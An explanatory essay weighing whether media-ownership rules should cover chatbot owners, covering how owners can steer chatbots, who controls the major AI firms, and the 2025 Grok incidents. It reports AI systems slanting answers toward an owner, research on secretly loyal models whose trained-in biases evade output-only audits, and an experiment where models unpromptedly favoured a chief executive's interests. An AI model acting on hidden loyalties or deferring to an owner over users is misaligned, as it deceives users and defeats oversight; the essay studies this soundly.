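# Should rules on media ownership and editorial control extend to chatbot owners?

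## Media rules and the ways an owner can steer a chatbot

A buyer who wants control of an American television network and the stations it owns needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC may approve a transfer of control over a station's licence only if the transfer serves the public interest. The application names the buyer and the other holders of significant stakes, and members of the public can object. After the purchase, the owner has to file ownership reports that anyone can read, and the stations have to tell viewers who paid for sponsored material. The same buyer could take over a chatbot (a mass-market AI assistant that answers questions in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok) without applying to any media regulator. Competition and securities laws would apply,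 as they do in other industries, but no American rule written for media owners would.

Media rules grew out of a worry that whoever controls what large numbers of people read or hear can sway public opinion and elections. German law calls this ability *Meinungsmacht*, or opinion power, as distinct from market power, such as the ability to raise prices. *Media Concentration Law* (Seipp, 2023) argues that European limits on media ownership exist to disperse opinion power, but mostly don't cover the digital platforms that now hold much of it. The article dates from the months when chatbots were first reaching a mass public. Chatbots now answer questions on politics and news for hundreds of millions of people, some of the companies that run them are each controlled by one person, and some owners have openly changed the answers. Whether media rules should extend to these owners depends partly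 on what the rules require and partly on the points at which an owner can influence a chatbot's answers.

### Four families of media rule

**Disclosure** rules require outlets to reveal who owns them and who pays for their content, and they apply to the press as well as broadcasters. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 obliges all news outlets to publish the names of direct and indirect owners whose stakes are large enough to give them influence. The United States has had a version for newspapers since 1912, when Congress required those using the cheap second-class postal rate to print their owners' names and label paid articles as advertisements. Owners under such rules can still slant coverage consistently towards one political side or their own interests, but readers at least learn who might be behind the slant.

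**Plurality** is the condition in which no single owner controls too much of what the public reads, watches or hears. Legislators pursue it with ownership caps and merger tests. In 2004 the US Congress capped the share of television households that one owner's stations may reach at 39%. That cap applies only to broadcasters, but France also forbids purchases that would give one owner more than 30% of daily newspaper circulation. According to Seipp, some European countries set thresholds for granting broadcasting licences, some limit the capital or votes that one person may hold in a media company, and some measure audience share. She found only six EU member states whose audience-share rules covered online media, and those rules covered only broadcasters' on-demand services, not news websites or platforms.

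British plurality law relies more on merger tests. A minister can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine whether a proposed media merger is in the public interest, and the test covers newspapers. In 2024 the government proposed extending it to online news publications, but not to aggregators or "online intermediaries", the services that stand between readers and publishers. A House of Lords committee objected in *The future of news*, calling the exclusion "oddly short sighted" because technology firms that summarise the news with AI were increasingly acting as publishers. It gave little weight to concerns about burdens on business, since ministers could limit the regime to the largest intermediaries and would investigate a merger only on public-interest grounds. Even an extended test would apply only to mergers, though, and ChatGPT won its audience without buying a rival.

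**Balance** rules govern what goes on air, and in both the United States and Britain they apply only to broadcasting. The best-known example, the American fairness doctrine, required broadcasters from 1949 to 1987 to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. It grew out of suspicion of station owners. In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, held that stations serve the public only if they give opposing opinions a fair chance to compete on the air, and it expected licence holders to keep their own opinions out of their broadcasts. The FCC went further in its 1941 Mayflower decision, which banned radio stations from taking sides in controversies, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule*.

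The fairness doctrine is gone, but the equal time rule, Section 315 of the Communications Act, remains in force. A station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer it to rivals for the same office, and it may not censor what a candidate says. Genuine news programmes are exempt. In January 2026 the FCC issued guidance that past exemptions for talk shows covered only the programmes that had asked for them. A month later, after the network's lawyers warned him against airing it, the CBS host Stephen Colbert kept an interview with the Texas politician James Talarico off the air and put it on YouTube. The equal time rule does not apply there, even to an interview it would cover on broadcast television.

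British broadcasters have a broader duty under Ofcom's code to present news with due impartiality. "Due" means adequate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. British newspapers, by contrast, may campaign for whomever they like. The US Supreme Court has also distinguished between broadcasters and newspapers. In 1969 it upheld a broadcaster's duty to offer a right of reply, but in 1974 it refused to impose one on a newspaper.

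The different rules for print and broadcasting reflect two ways of bringing diverse views to the public. External pluralism relies on many outlets with different owners, each free to take sides, and a country with a dozen competing newspapers can have it without any rule on content. Internal pluralism requires a single outlet to present several sides, and lawmakers turned to it when a few stations held all the available frequencies. Neither model fits chatbots neatly, because several companies compete, as newspapers do, but a user typically asks one chatbot and gets one composed answer. The Lords committee noted that what a casual user thinks may depend on whether AI gives a single answer on current affairs or a variety of views.

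Rules on the **separation of owner from editor** limit what an owner may order. The European Media Freedom Act, which covers both press and broadcasting, requires news outlets to take measures to let editors decide freely within the outlet's established editorial line. The outlet chooses the measures, and the owner can still set the line. Newspapers have more often separated owner from editor through trusts and conditions of sale than through statute. American law has no comparable rule. The owner of an American newspaper may dictate every editorial, and the FCC holds a station's licensee responsible for its programming, which pushes control towards the owner.

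### Where an owner can intervene

A newspaper owner can rearrange the front page, but a chatbot's answers depend on the text a company trained it on, how the company shaped its behaviour afterwards, and the instructions, search results and filters used when it responds.

The slowest way for an owner to steer a chatbot is through its training data. Developers build a language model by having it predict the next word across trillions of words of text, and the model learns facts, style and associations from that text. Staff decide which websites to copy, which archives to license, what to discard and how heavily to weight the rest. An owner could have them drop a hostile newspaper or count a friendly one several times. The change would take effect only when the company trained a new base model, which takes months and, for a leading system, costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Dropping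 a newspaper would also be a clumsy way to slant the model, because the paper's views would still reach it through other sources that quoted them.

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a company left certain newspapers out of its training data. Publishers told the Lords committee that they often cannot tell why a crawler, the software that copies web pages, is collecting material, and that secrecy makes unlawful copying hard to prove. The committee suggested that developers provide lists of websites, or that vetted researchers or a regulatory unit act as an "honest broker" and inspect the data on others' behalf. These suggestions were about copyright, but a political researcher could use the same list to see which newspapers a company had left out, though not how much weight it gave the others. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, which is much less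 detailed than an inventory.

The base model that comes out of this process can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. The company then shapes how the model behaves and what it will say in a later stage called post-training. Staff write examples of good answers. Human raters or another AI model then compare pairs of answers under written guidelines, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. An owner can steer the model far more effectively at this stage. For example, rewriting the guidelines to reward scepticism towards established newspapers would change the answers even to questions the staff had never looked at, because the model generalises from the rated examples. A round of post-training takes days or weeks and uses a small fraction of the computing needed to train a new base model.

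Outsiders can see only part of how a company steers its chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Companies generally keep the training examples, the ratings and the raters' detailed instructions private. Outsiders therefore rely on audits, tests that put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and measure its answers. An audit can show that a chatbot leans, but not that anyone ordered the lean, which could just as well come from the raters' own opinions or the training text. A regulator could therefore use audits to enforce a balance rule, which concerns the chatbot's output. To enforce a rule against owners' interference, the regulator would need internal records or a witness to prove that the owner gave an instruction.

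An owner can steer a chatbot quickly by editing its system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the chatbot reads before every conversation. An employee can add a sentence in ordinary language telling the chatbot to distrust certain outlets or avoid a subject, and within minutes the sentence applies to every new conversation, at almost no cost. xAI has changed Grok's answers this way. Deleting the sentence is just as easy, so an owner could slant a chatbot's answers for the last week of an election campaign and leave no trace in the model itself. The method's weakness is that models sometimes apply an instruction where it makes no sense, or recite it to a user who asks. xAI and Anthropic have both published system prompts for their consumer chatbots, but users cannot independently confirm that the published text is the text in use.

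For breaking news, the choice of search sources probably matters more than anything in training, because a model's training text ends at a certain date. When a user asks about yesterday's vote, the chatbot queries a search engine, receives a ranked list of pages and writes an answer from some of them. The company can pick the search engine, block particular sites, or favour publishers with which it has a licensing deal. It can also favour a sister company, and Grok draws on posts from X, the social network under the same ownership. Editing a list of permitted or preferred sites takes minutes or hours. This is the easiest form of owner control to observe, since chatbots commonly link to the pages they used and a researcher can count which outlets appear. The links don't show which pages the system ranked too low to use or never searched. The Lords committee expected smaller outlets without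 licensing deals to lose exposure as search moves to AI, and thought it conceivable that technology firms might one day buy news outlets to secure a supply of journalism.

Filters are the last stage, where a separate program checks the user's question or the draft answer and can block it, replace it or send the user elsewhere. Google used a restriction of this type in 2024, when its Gemini chatbot declined many questions about elections and pointed users to Google Search. A crude filter on names or keywords takes hours to set up. One that recognises a topic however the user phrases it takes longer, because engineers have to train and test it. Users can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but not when a filter discards one draft and lets a milder one through.

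A newspaper owner who wants a different line has to work through an editor and reporters, who may argue, resign or leak, and rivals can read the result in print. Employees of an AI company can also resign or leak, and a new round of post-training involves many of them. But a change to the system prompt may need only one willing person, and its results appear in private conversations, worded differently each time. Separation rules protect an editor, but at an AI company several teams share the decisions an editor would make, so a legislator who wanted to copy such a rule would have to decide whose judgement it protects.

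### Who controls the main chatbots

Three of the five leading chatbots belong to companies in which one or two people hold most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. Grok's developer, xAI, merged first with X and then with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its flotation, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, his Class B shares alone carry about 81.1% of the votes, and they elect a majority of the board. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he could lose those posts only by voting against himself, as investment fund overseers pointed out in a letter reported by Fortune (2026).

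Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta with a much smaller stake than Musk has in SpaceX, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). At Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin need to vote together to have a majority. All ten shareholder proposals failed at the company's annual meeting in June 2026.

OpenAI has no shareholder of this type. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company that runs ChatGPT and can replace them at any time. There is little separation between the two bodies, since all but one of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board when the arrangement took effect in October 2025. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who campaign for tighter oversight of OpenAI, point out in *We got California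 to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation's power comes from a special Class N share, so it could sell its entire financial stake and still choose the board.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and that it lapses once the holding company has had fewer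 than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. The percentages don't make clear which side would win a dispute, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

| Chatbot and company | Who has the final say | Means of control | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI, part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | About 81.1% of votes through Class B shares | Amended prospectus, 2026 |
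| Meta AI (Meta) | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% of votes on about 13% of the shares | May 2026 |
| Gemini (Google, part of Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, jointly | 52.7% of votes | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and replaces all directors; 26% of the equity | October 2025 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders: 50.1% of general votes. Trust: elects most of the board | November 2026 |

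A media rule based on the largest financial stake would often pick out the wrong party. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's operating company in October 2025, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, but appoints none of the company's directors. The founders' controlling share in Anthropic carries no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock without votes, so a cap on capital would count Google's interest in a competing chatbot, while a cap on votes would not. A cap on votes would also miss the OpenAI Foundation, whose power comes from its right to appoint directors. To find the owner with power over a chatbot's answers, a regulator would have to determine who can hire and dismiss the people who run it.

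Much of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from disclosures required by securities law. SpaceX and Anthropic published their voting structures because they were selling shares, SpaceX in June 2026 and Anthropic in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI submitted its draft IPO papers confidentially in June (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). Securities law is designed for people deciding whether to invest. It doesn't give someone who asks a chatbot about an election the right to know who controls the chatbot, and a company that stays private can leave most questions unanswered in public, even those investors would ask.

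## Whether the reasons for regulating media owners apply to chatbots

Governments have justified media rules on the grounds that broadcast frequencies are scarce, that broadcasting is especially influential, that a few people could dominate public opinion, and that audiences may not know an owner's interests. These reasons support different rules, and some apply to chatbots much better than others.

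### Testing the reasons on chatbots

The scarcity argument holds that the state has to choose who may broadcast, because only so many stations can use the radio spectrum before their signals interfere. A licence holder therefore has a privilege that the state denies to others, and in return the state may make the holder air views other than its own. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1969. Ten years earlier, the economist Ronald Coase had objected that almost all resources are scarce, so scarcity could not justify so much state interference. Zhang (2024) recounts in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that the FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987 because radio and television stations had multiplied.

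Chatbots don't use broadcast frequencies, and ChatGPT already had more than ten rivals when Zhang was writing in early 2024. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but newspapers have long faced economic scarcity too. The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker (2002) reports in *Media Concentration* that 689 American cities and towns had competing daily papers in 1910, 181 in 1940 and 14 in 2002. Economic scarcity may justify limits on ownership, but the Supreme Court did not accept it as grounds for a right of reply in print.

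European law has relied more on the argument that if a medium sways people more than print does, its owners need stricter rules. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights said broadcasting had a "more immediate and powerful effect" than print, a passage cited by Helberger (2020) in *The Political Power of Platforms*. Chatbots might meet that condition, because they answer objections, adapt to the person asking, and present one voice where a television debate would have several. Zhang is sceptical, because people said similar things about radio a century ago. One congressman warned that no agency was "so fraught with possibilities for service of good or evil", and Zhang thinks regulators habitually overrate the dangers of new media. But the alarm about radio doesn't show that alarm about chatbots is wrong, and experiments can measure whether chatbots are unusually persuasive.

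Baker starts from the premise that no person or group in a democracy should hold too large a share of the power to shape public opinion. He adds that owners have real discretion over content, because audience demand doesn't fully determine what a profitable outlet publishes. He concludes that concentrated ownership gives a few people political power that voters never granted them, and that the law should spread ownership widely. He calls this danger the "Berlusconi impropriety", after Silvio Berlusconi, who bought Italy's three main private television networks and used them to become prime minister twice. Baker's argument doesn't depend on frequencies or on how persuasive a particular medium is.

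Baker compared spreading media power to spreading votes. Nobody would ask for proof that a citizen with a thousand votes had misused them, so he didn't need evidence that media owners had abused their power. He also argued, on practical grounds, that several competing watchdogs will probably uncover more wrongdoing than one, and that governments or companies find it easier to buy or intimidate a few outlets than many. The point about intimidation applies directly to chatbots, since a president who wanted more favorable answers about his record would need to pressure only about five companies. The watchdog point applies less well, because chatbots mostly repackage reporting done by others.

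Helberger reaches a similar position through the concept of opinion power, the power to influence public opinion. The concept comes from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which expressed concern in a 1986 ruling about any single actor gaining a dominant share of this power. She argues that social media companies hold opinion power even though their users write the posts, because the companies decide what gets attention. She calls their ability to make others depend on them, including newspapers and political parties, "systemic opinion power". She considers the mere possibility that a company could use such power for its own political ends a threat to democracy. Chatbots fit the concept more easily than social networks do, because the company's own system writes the answers. Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024), in *Between the cracks*, add that platform companies increasingly supply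 the AI that newsrooms use to gather, produce and distribute news. An owner could therefore influence newspapers without buying any.

The dispersal argument applies to chatbots if they supply enough of the public's political information, which can be judged from usage figures. It supports caps, merger tests and help for rivals, but not rules about what any single chatbot should answer.

The last reason is that owners may have hidden interests. People discount advice when they know the adviser stands to gain, but they can't do so if they don't know who owns the outlet or what else the owner has at stake, so the law should make owners disclose this. Baker describes a case from 1995, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* pulled an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive. CBS then belonged to Loews, which also owned the tobacco company Lorillard. Lorillard was buying brands from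 the company Wigand would have exposed, and Lorillard's president, the son of Loews' head, was among the people the programme would have accused of lying to Congress. Commentators suspected that these interests led CBS to pull the interview, though CBS may instead have feared a lawsuit while it was being sold.

This reason applies to chatbots almost unchanged. Grok's owner sells rocket launches and Gemini's sells advertising, and users ask both chatbots about politics that affects those businesses. A chatbot may need more disclosure than a newspaper, because its conversations can touch on any of the owner's interests, and a notice on the company's website would do little for someone asking about a launch contract. Seipp cautions that transparency alone doesn't protect free opinion. People also need to understand what a company discloses and have some choice about what to do next.

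### What a chatbot most resembles

Lawyers often decide how to treat a new medium by comparing it with an old one. Whitney and Simpson (2019), in *Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage*, criticise American courts and scholars for likening search engines to newspapers and then giving them the same free-speech protection. They point out that other comparisons are available and that some lead to the opposite result. A safer approach is to ask which features of the older medium justified its rule, and whether chatbots share them.

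| Medium | Who picks the topic | Whether others can see the same text | Rivals | Switching | Rule the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Editor | Yes | Many nationally, often one locally | Easy where a rival exists | Named owners and ownership limits, with freedom to take sides |
| Broadcaster | Editor | Yes | Few at first, many now | Easy | Licensing and balance |
| Search engine | User | Mostly, by repeating the search | Few | Easy | Even-handed ranking, no rule or honesty, depending on the theory |
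| Encyclopedia | Reader, from entries that editors choose | Yes | Few | Easy | Open text and public correction |
| Personal adviser | Client | No | Many | Harder, because the adviser knows the client | Loyalty and disclosure of conflicts |
| Chatbot | Mostly the user | Rarely | A few large, many small | Easy, until it holds the user's history and files | |

The newspaper comparison captures the owner's role well, since in both cases a private company publishes text in its own voice. But an editor can put a neglected subject on the front page, while a chatbot mostly responds to users' questions. Its owner therefore has less power to set the agenda and more over how the answer frames the subject. For the same reason, the fairness doctrine's duty to cover controversial issues makes little sense for chatbots, but its duty to include contrasting views would at least make sense when someone asks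 about a controversy.

Chatbot answers are less visible to the public than the output of any other medium in the table except the personal adviser, because critics have no shared text to point to. A rival paper can quote a dishonest editorial, and readers of an encyclopedia can all see the same faulty entry. The comparison with encyclopedias would support opening the text to inspection, but a chatbot has no master text to publish. The nearest substitute is repeated testing by outsiders.

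People have already had this debate about search engines. In *Speech Engines* (2014), James Grimmelmann describes the two theories that dominated it. One treats a search engine as a conduit for other people's websites, which suggests a duty to rank them even-handedly, and the other treats it as an editor, which suggests not regulating it. He rejects both and proposes that a search engine is an adviser that helps users find what they are looking for. According to his summary, The Laboratorium's *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), disagreement about the right results is no basis for regulation, but the law may prevent dishonesty.

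The adviser theory suits chatbots even better, because people bring them personal problems and act on the replies. It would allow an openly conservative or socialist chatbot but forbid one that secretly served its owner while claiming to serve the user. However, a duty owed to each user separately doesn't address Baker's concern about concentration. The law can treat a financial adviser's dishonesty as a private wrong because there are thousands of other advisers, each with a limited number of clients, whereas a single chatbot may advise a large part of the electorate. Its owner would still have that power even if they were candid with every user.

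### The case against extending media rules

Zhang argues that competition can deal with most bad chatbot output, including bias. Companies compete on the relevance, quality and speed of their answers, and a dissatisfied user can easily switch to a rival. Unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't become more useful to a person because her friends use it. Zhang cites a 2009 study of 14.2 million search-engine users, about two-thirds of whom used different engines in different sessions. Users can also check a chatbot against newspapers, television and websites. He argues that not everybody has to check, because a company that loses its critical users has reason to improve its product for the rest.

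Zhang considers the objection that people will come to rely on chatbots and stop checking their answers. He replies that loyalty to a good product does no harm, and that critical users will leave if quality falls. He argues that regulation burdens small firms most and can entrench the companies it was meant to restrain, and notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for government licences. Zhang opposes licensing, broad bans on content and compulsory curation of training data. He supports transparency rules and audits to check that companies obey them, though the audits would not judge whether chatbots' answers are unbiased.

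Zhang's argument works best for faults that users can see. He concedes that people may not notice when search rankings get worse, but thinks they would easily tell a better chatbot from a worse one. That is plausible when a chatbot produces nonsense or invents facts. It is much less plausible when a fluent, true answer leaves out a scandal about the owner, because users would already have to know about the scandal to notice the omission. His evidence that people distrust AI-written news comes from a 2022 study of headlines, published before ChatGPT existed.

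Competition also rewards companies for pleasing their customers, but some of the harm from slant falls on other people. Jolly and Pickard, in *Towards a Media Democracy Agenda*, explain that Baker saw large effects on third parties as one reason why media markets fail. A citizen who votes on bad information suffers only a tiny part of the resulting harm, so she has little reason to pay for better information or spend time checking what she has. An owner whom shareholders cannot remove may also accept losing some customers to gain political influence. And if users choose chatbots that share their politics, competition will produce external pluralism, much like a partisan press, without correcting any chatbot's slant.

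The outside sources that Zhang relies on may also weaken. He accepts that a chatbot that reproduces newspaper articles for free could take the papers' revenue and damage the whole information market, and he supports rules against such copying. Seipp and colleagues' point about newsrooms adds to the problem, because a newspaper that depends on a company's AI is a less independent check on that company's chatbot. These problems don't defeat Zhang's case for keeping entry easy, which Baker's argument for dispersal also supports, but they undercut the claim that competition alone will correct slant.

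A second objection is that deciding what values to give a model is editorial judgment. Someone at the company chooses which sources to trust and how to describe a disputed event, as an editor would, so a government that may not overrule editors may not overrule the company either. The legal scholar Tim Wu tried to counter this argument for search engines by proposing that automated choices should generally not get full free-speech protection. A Cato Institute commentary rejected the distinction, and the ACLU said it was too early to draw a sharp line between automated and human speech, because Google's algorithms reflect human judgments about what people would find useful.

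Wu made an exception for cases where a person makes a specific choice about specific content. An owner who personally writes a political instruction into a chatbot's system prompt makes exactly that kind of choice, so the exception would, awkwardly, give the most deliberate slant the best claim to protection. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute answers that courts should not privilege secret algorithmic manipulation of people who have little idea of its source. That argument works against concealment but doesn't apply to an owner who announces his politics. Baker's answer is that press freedom might belong to editors and journalists when they conflict with the people who supply the capital, though an AI company has no obvious editor.

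Rules on ownership structure avoid much of the dispute. Baker preferred content-neutral ownership rules to rules on what an outlet must publish. Requiring a company to name its controlling shareholder, or stopping it from buying a competitor, does not restrict its choice of values.

Critics also argue that there is no neutral setting to enforce. Every answer about abortion or Taiwan involves choices about which words to use, where to start and what to leave out, and people disagree about which choices are fair. Without an agreed standard, a company can't know how to comply. Search engines are the closest precedent. According to the blog post *Grimmelman non search neutrality* (2011), Grimmelmann found eight possible meanings of "search neutrality" and judged the concept incoherent.

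The objection is right that perfect neutrality is impossible, but Britain's due impartiality rule for broadcasters never assumed otherwise. Regulators can also test for narrower faults. They could ask a chatbot the same question about its owner's company and a competitor, or swap the names of two political parties in a question, and compare the answers. They could also check whether the chatbot follows the model specification its developer published. These tests still involve judgment, since two companies or two parties may deserve different answers. Disclosure rules and ownership limits don't require a neutral standard.

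The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator enforcing balance would become an editor, because officials would have to decide which views deserve a place and how much space each should get. That would move power over opinion from several owners to one government, and people ask chatbots about that government's own record. China's 2023 rules, as Zhang describes them, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Democracies have also abused their powers over media. Baker recalls President Nixon's plan to retaliate against the *Washington Post* for its Watergate reporting by causing trouble over its broadcast licences. Seipp and colleagues point to Hungary's 2011 media law, which limited the independence of the media authorities.

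Companies might also respond to vague duties by having their chatbots refuse political questions, a result Zhang calls "SorryGPT". Helberger worries that when governments make platforms responsible for policing speech, they confirm the platforms' role in governing it and so increase their political power. A law ordering chatbot companies to suppress misinformation would have the same effect, because it would give the owners official authority to decide what counts as true.

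Supporters of balance rules can reply that somebody edits the answers anyway, and that an independent regulator with public procedures, subject to the courts, is easier to hold to account than a private owner. That argument is fair where one chatbot dominates. Where several compete, the gain in accountability seems too small to justify the risk, because the regulator's mistakes would affect all of them at once. Baker, who wanted far stricter ownership rules than American law provides, thought that a legal duty of social responsibility was incompatible with a free press. He wanted more owners, and Helberger wanted to build up "countervailing powers", neither of which requires an official to grade answers.

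### Loyalties an owner could hide in a model

Newspaper readers could see what an owner had printed, but the owner of an AI company might be able to hide favouritism inside the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, says these loyalties range from narrow ones, in which a set trigger produces a set action, to broad ones, in which the model continuously judges when and how to help. A chatbot with a narrow loyalty might answer normally until someone in a contested district asked about one candidate, and then leave out the main criticism of him.

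The case against regulation relies on safeguards that fail when a chatbot's loyalty is secret. Kwon and colleagues accept that market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with an open loyalty, such as a directive in a published model specification. But users can't leave over a slant that neither they nor rival companies can detect. Outside audits may also fail. As a demonstration, researchers have already trained loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and tests that examine only a model's answers didn't detect them. Publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal such a loyalty, because it would be in the model's parameters.

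A hidden loyalty in a model might also outlast the owner's departure, whereas a press baron's campaign usually ended when the paper changed hands. It could also spread to products that other firms build on the model. The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives are unusually well placed to install one, because they have direct access to the training systems and can bypass monitoring. They would still risk an employee noticing and talking.

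The evidence so far shows that hidden loyalties are possible, but not that an owner has trained one into a public chatbot. The deployed example Kwon and colleagues give is a model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, and outsiders could observe that behaviour. The danger justifies letting independent inspectors examine training records and the model itself, and protecting employees who report what they saw. Existing media disclosure rules require much less, because a newspaper's contents were never secret.

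A model can also favour someone without anyone having planned it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models by giving them identical information about an investment and changing only the two sentences in the system prompt that specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Models that reported to the chief executive tended to favour that person's private incentives, even at the company's expense, though nobody had told them to. The experiment concerned AI advisers inside a business, so it doesn't show that public chatbots favour their owners. But a rule that only forbids owners to give political orders would not cover favouritism that arises without an order, as it did in these experiments.

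## What chatbot owners have changed, and what tests of political slant show

Grok's political changes are the best documented of any leading chatbot's, partly because so many of its replies are public. X users can tag its account under a post, and anyone can read the reply. Between February and July 2025, xAI repeatedly had to explain answers that shielded its owner or echoed his politics, and in July it also had to explain posts that praised Hitler.

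### The Grok incidents of 2025

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, X users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. They found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Outsiders have only Babuschkin's word that Musk was not involved.

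On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO Max with passages on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk was promoting at the time. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI ignored reporters for more than a day. The company then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't name the person responsible but said the person had bypassed its code review. It promised stricter review, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The change came to light because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected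 only questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for the model's normal output.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in its training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies included a false claim that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Around the Fourth of July weekend, xAI rewrote the system prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. One user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, wrote that it was unclear whether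 Musk was behind the changes.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI froze its account on X, though KEYT reported that people could still use the private chat. The company apologised and blamed a separate software update. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had restored discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and had run for 16 hours. A statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, shows that one of these instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The experts cited by Czopek put more weight on Grok's training material and on the newly published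 instructions. Both explanations could be true, and only xAI has the records needed to work out how much each contributed.

Musk's own account establishes that an owner took part in setting this chatbot's instructions. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he complained that it was hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler", and wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". He blamed the "garbage" that the underlying model had absorbed and said the next one would be better. He didn't say in the post which lines of the prompt he wrote.

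Users of Grok 4, released on 9 July, saw it search X for Musk's opinions before it answered questions about abortion, immigration or the Middle East. When asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it ran a search limited to Musk's posts. It did not look for his views when asked about the best type of mango. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, but included one to seek sources from all sides. Willison, who reproduced the searches, doubted that a hidden instruction was responsible. He thought the model had probably reasoned that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so Musk's views were a guide to its own.

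xAI gave much the same explanation. By 15 July it had added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, and it said a repair to the model itself was on the way. If this account is right, nobody ordered the deference, and it resembles the unplanned favouritism towards a chief executive that turned up in the *Loyalty Capture* experiments.

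### What the New York Times measured

The incidents prove that Grok's instructions changed, but they are little evidence of how far its everyday answers moved. The New York Times tried to measure this in a September 2025 analysis. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets software developers query the model directly. In each round they supplied a system prompt that xAI had used on an earlier date, which let them recreate the chatbot's older behaviour, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

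The table lists two of the changes the Times found and an exchange on X described in WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: declined to say without "neutral statistics" | 6 July: more incidents associated with the left | Musk promised a fix, and xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect |
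| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two | xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates | Musk said he would fix the answer by morning |

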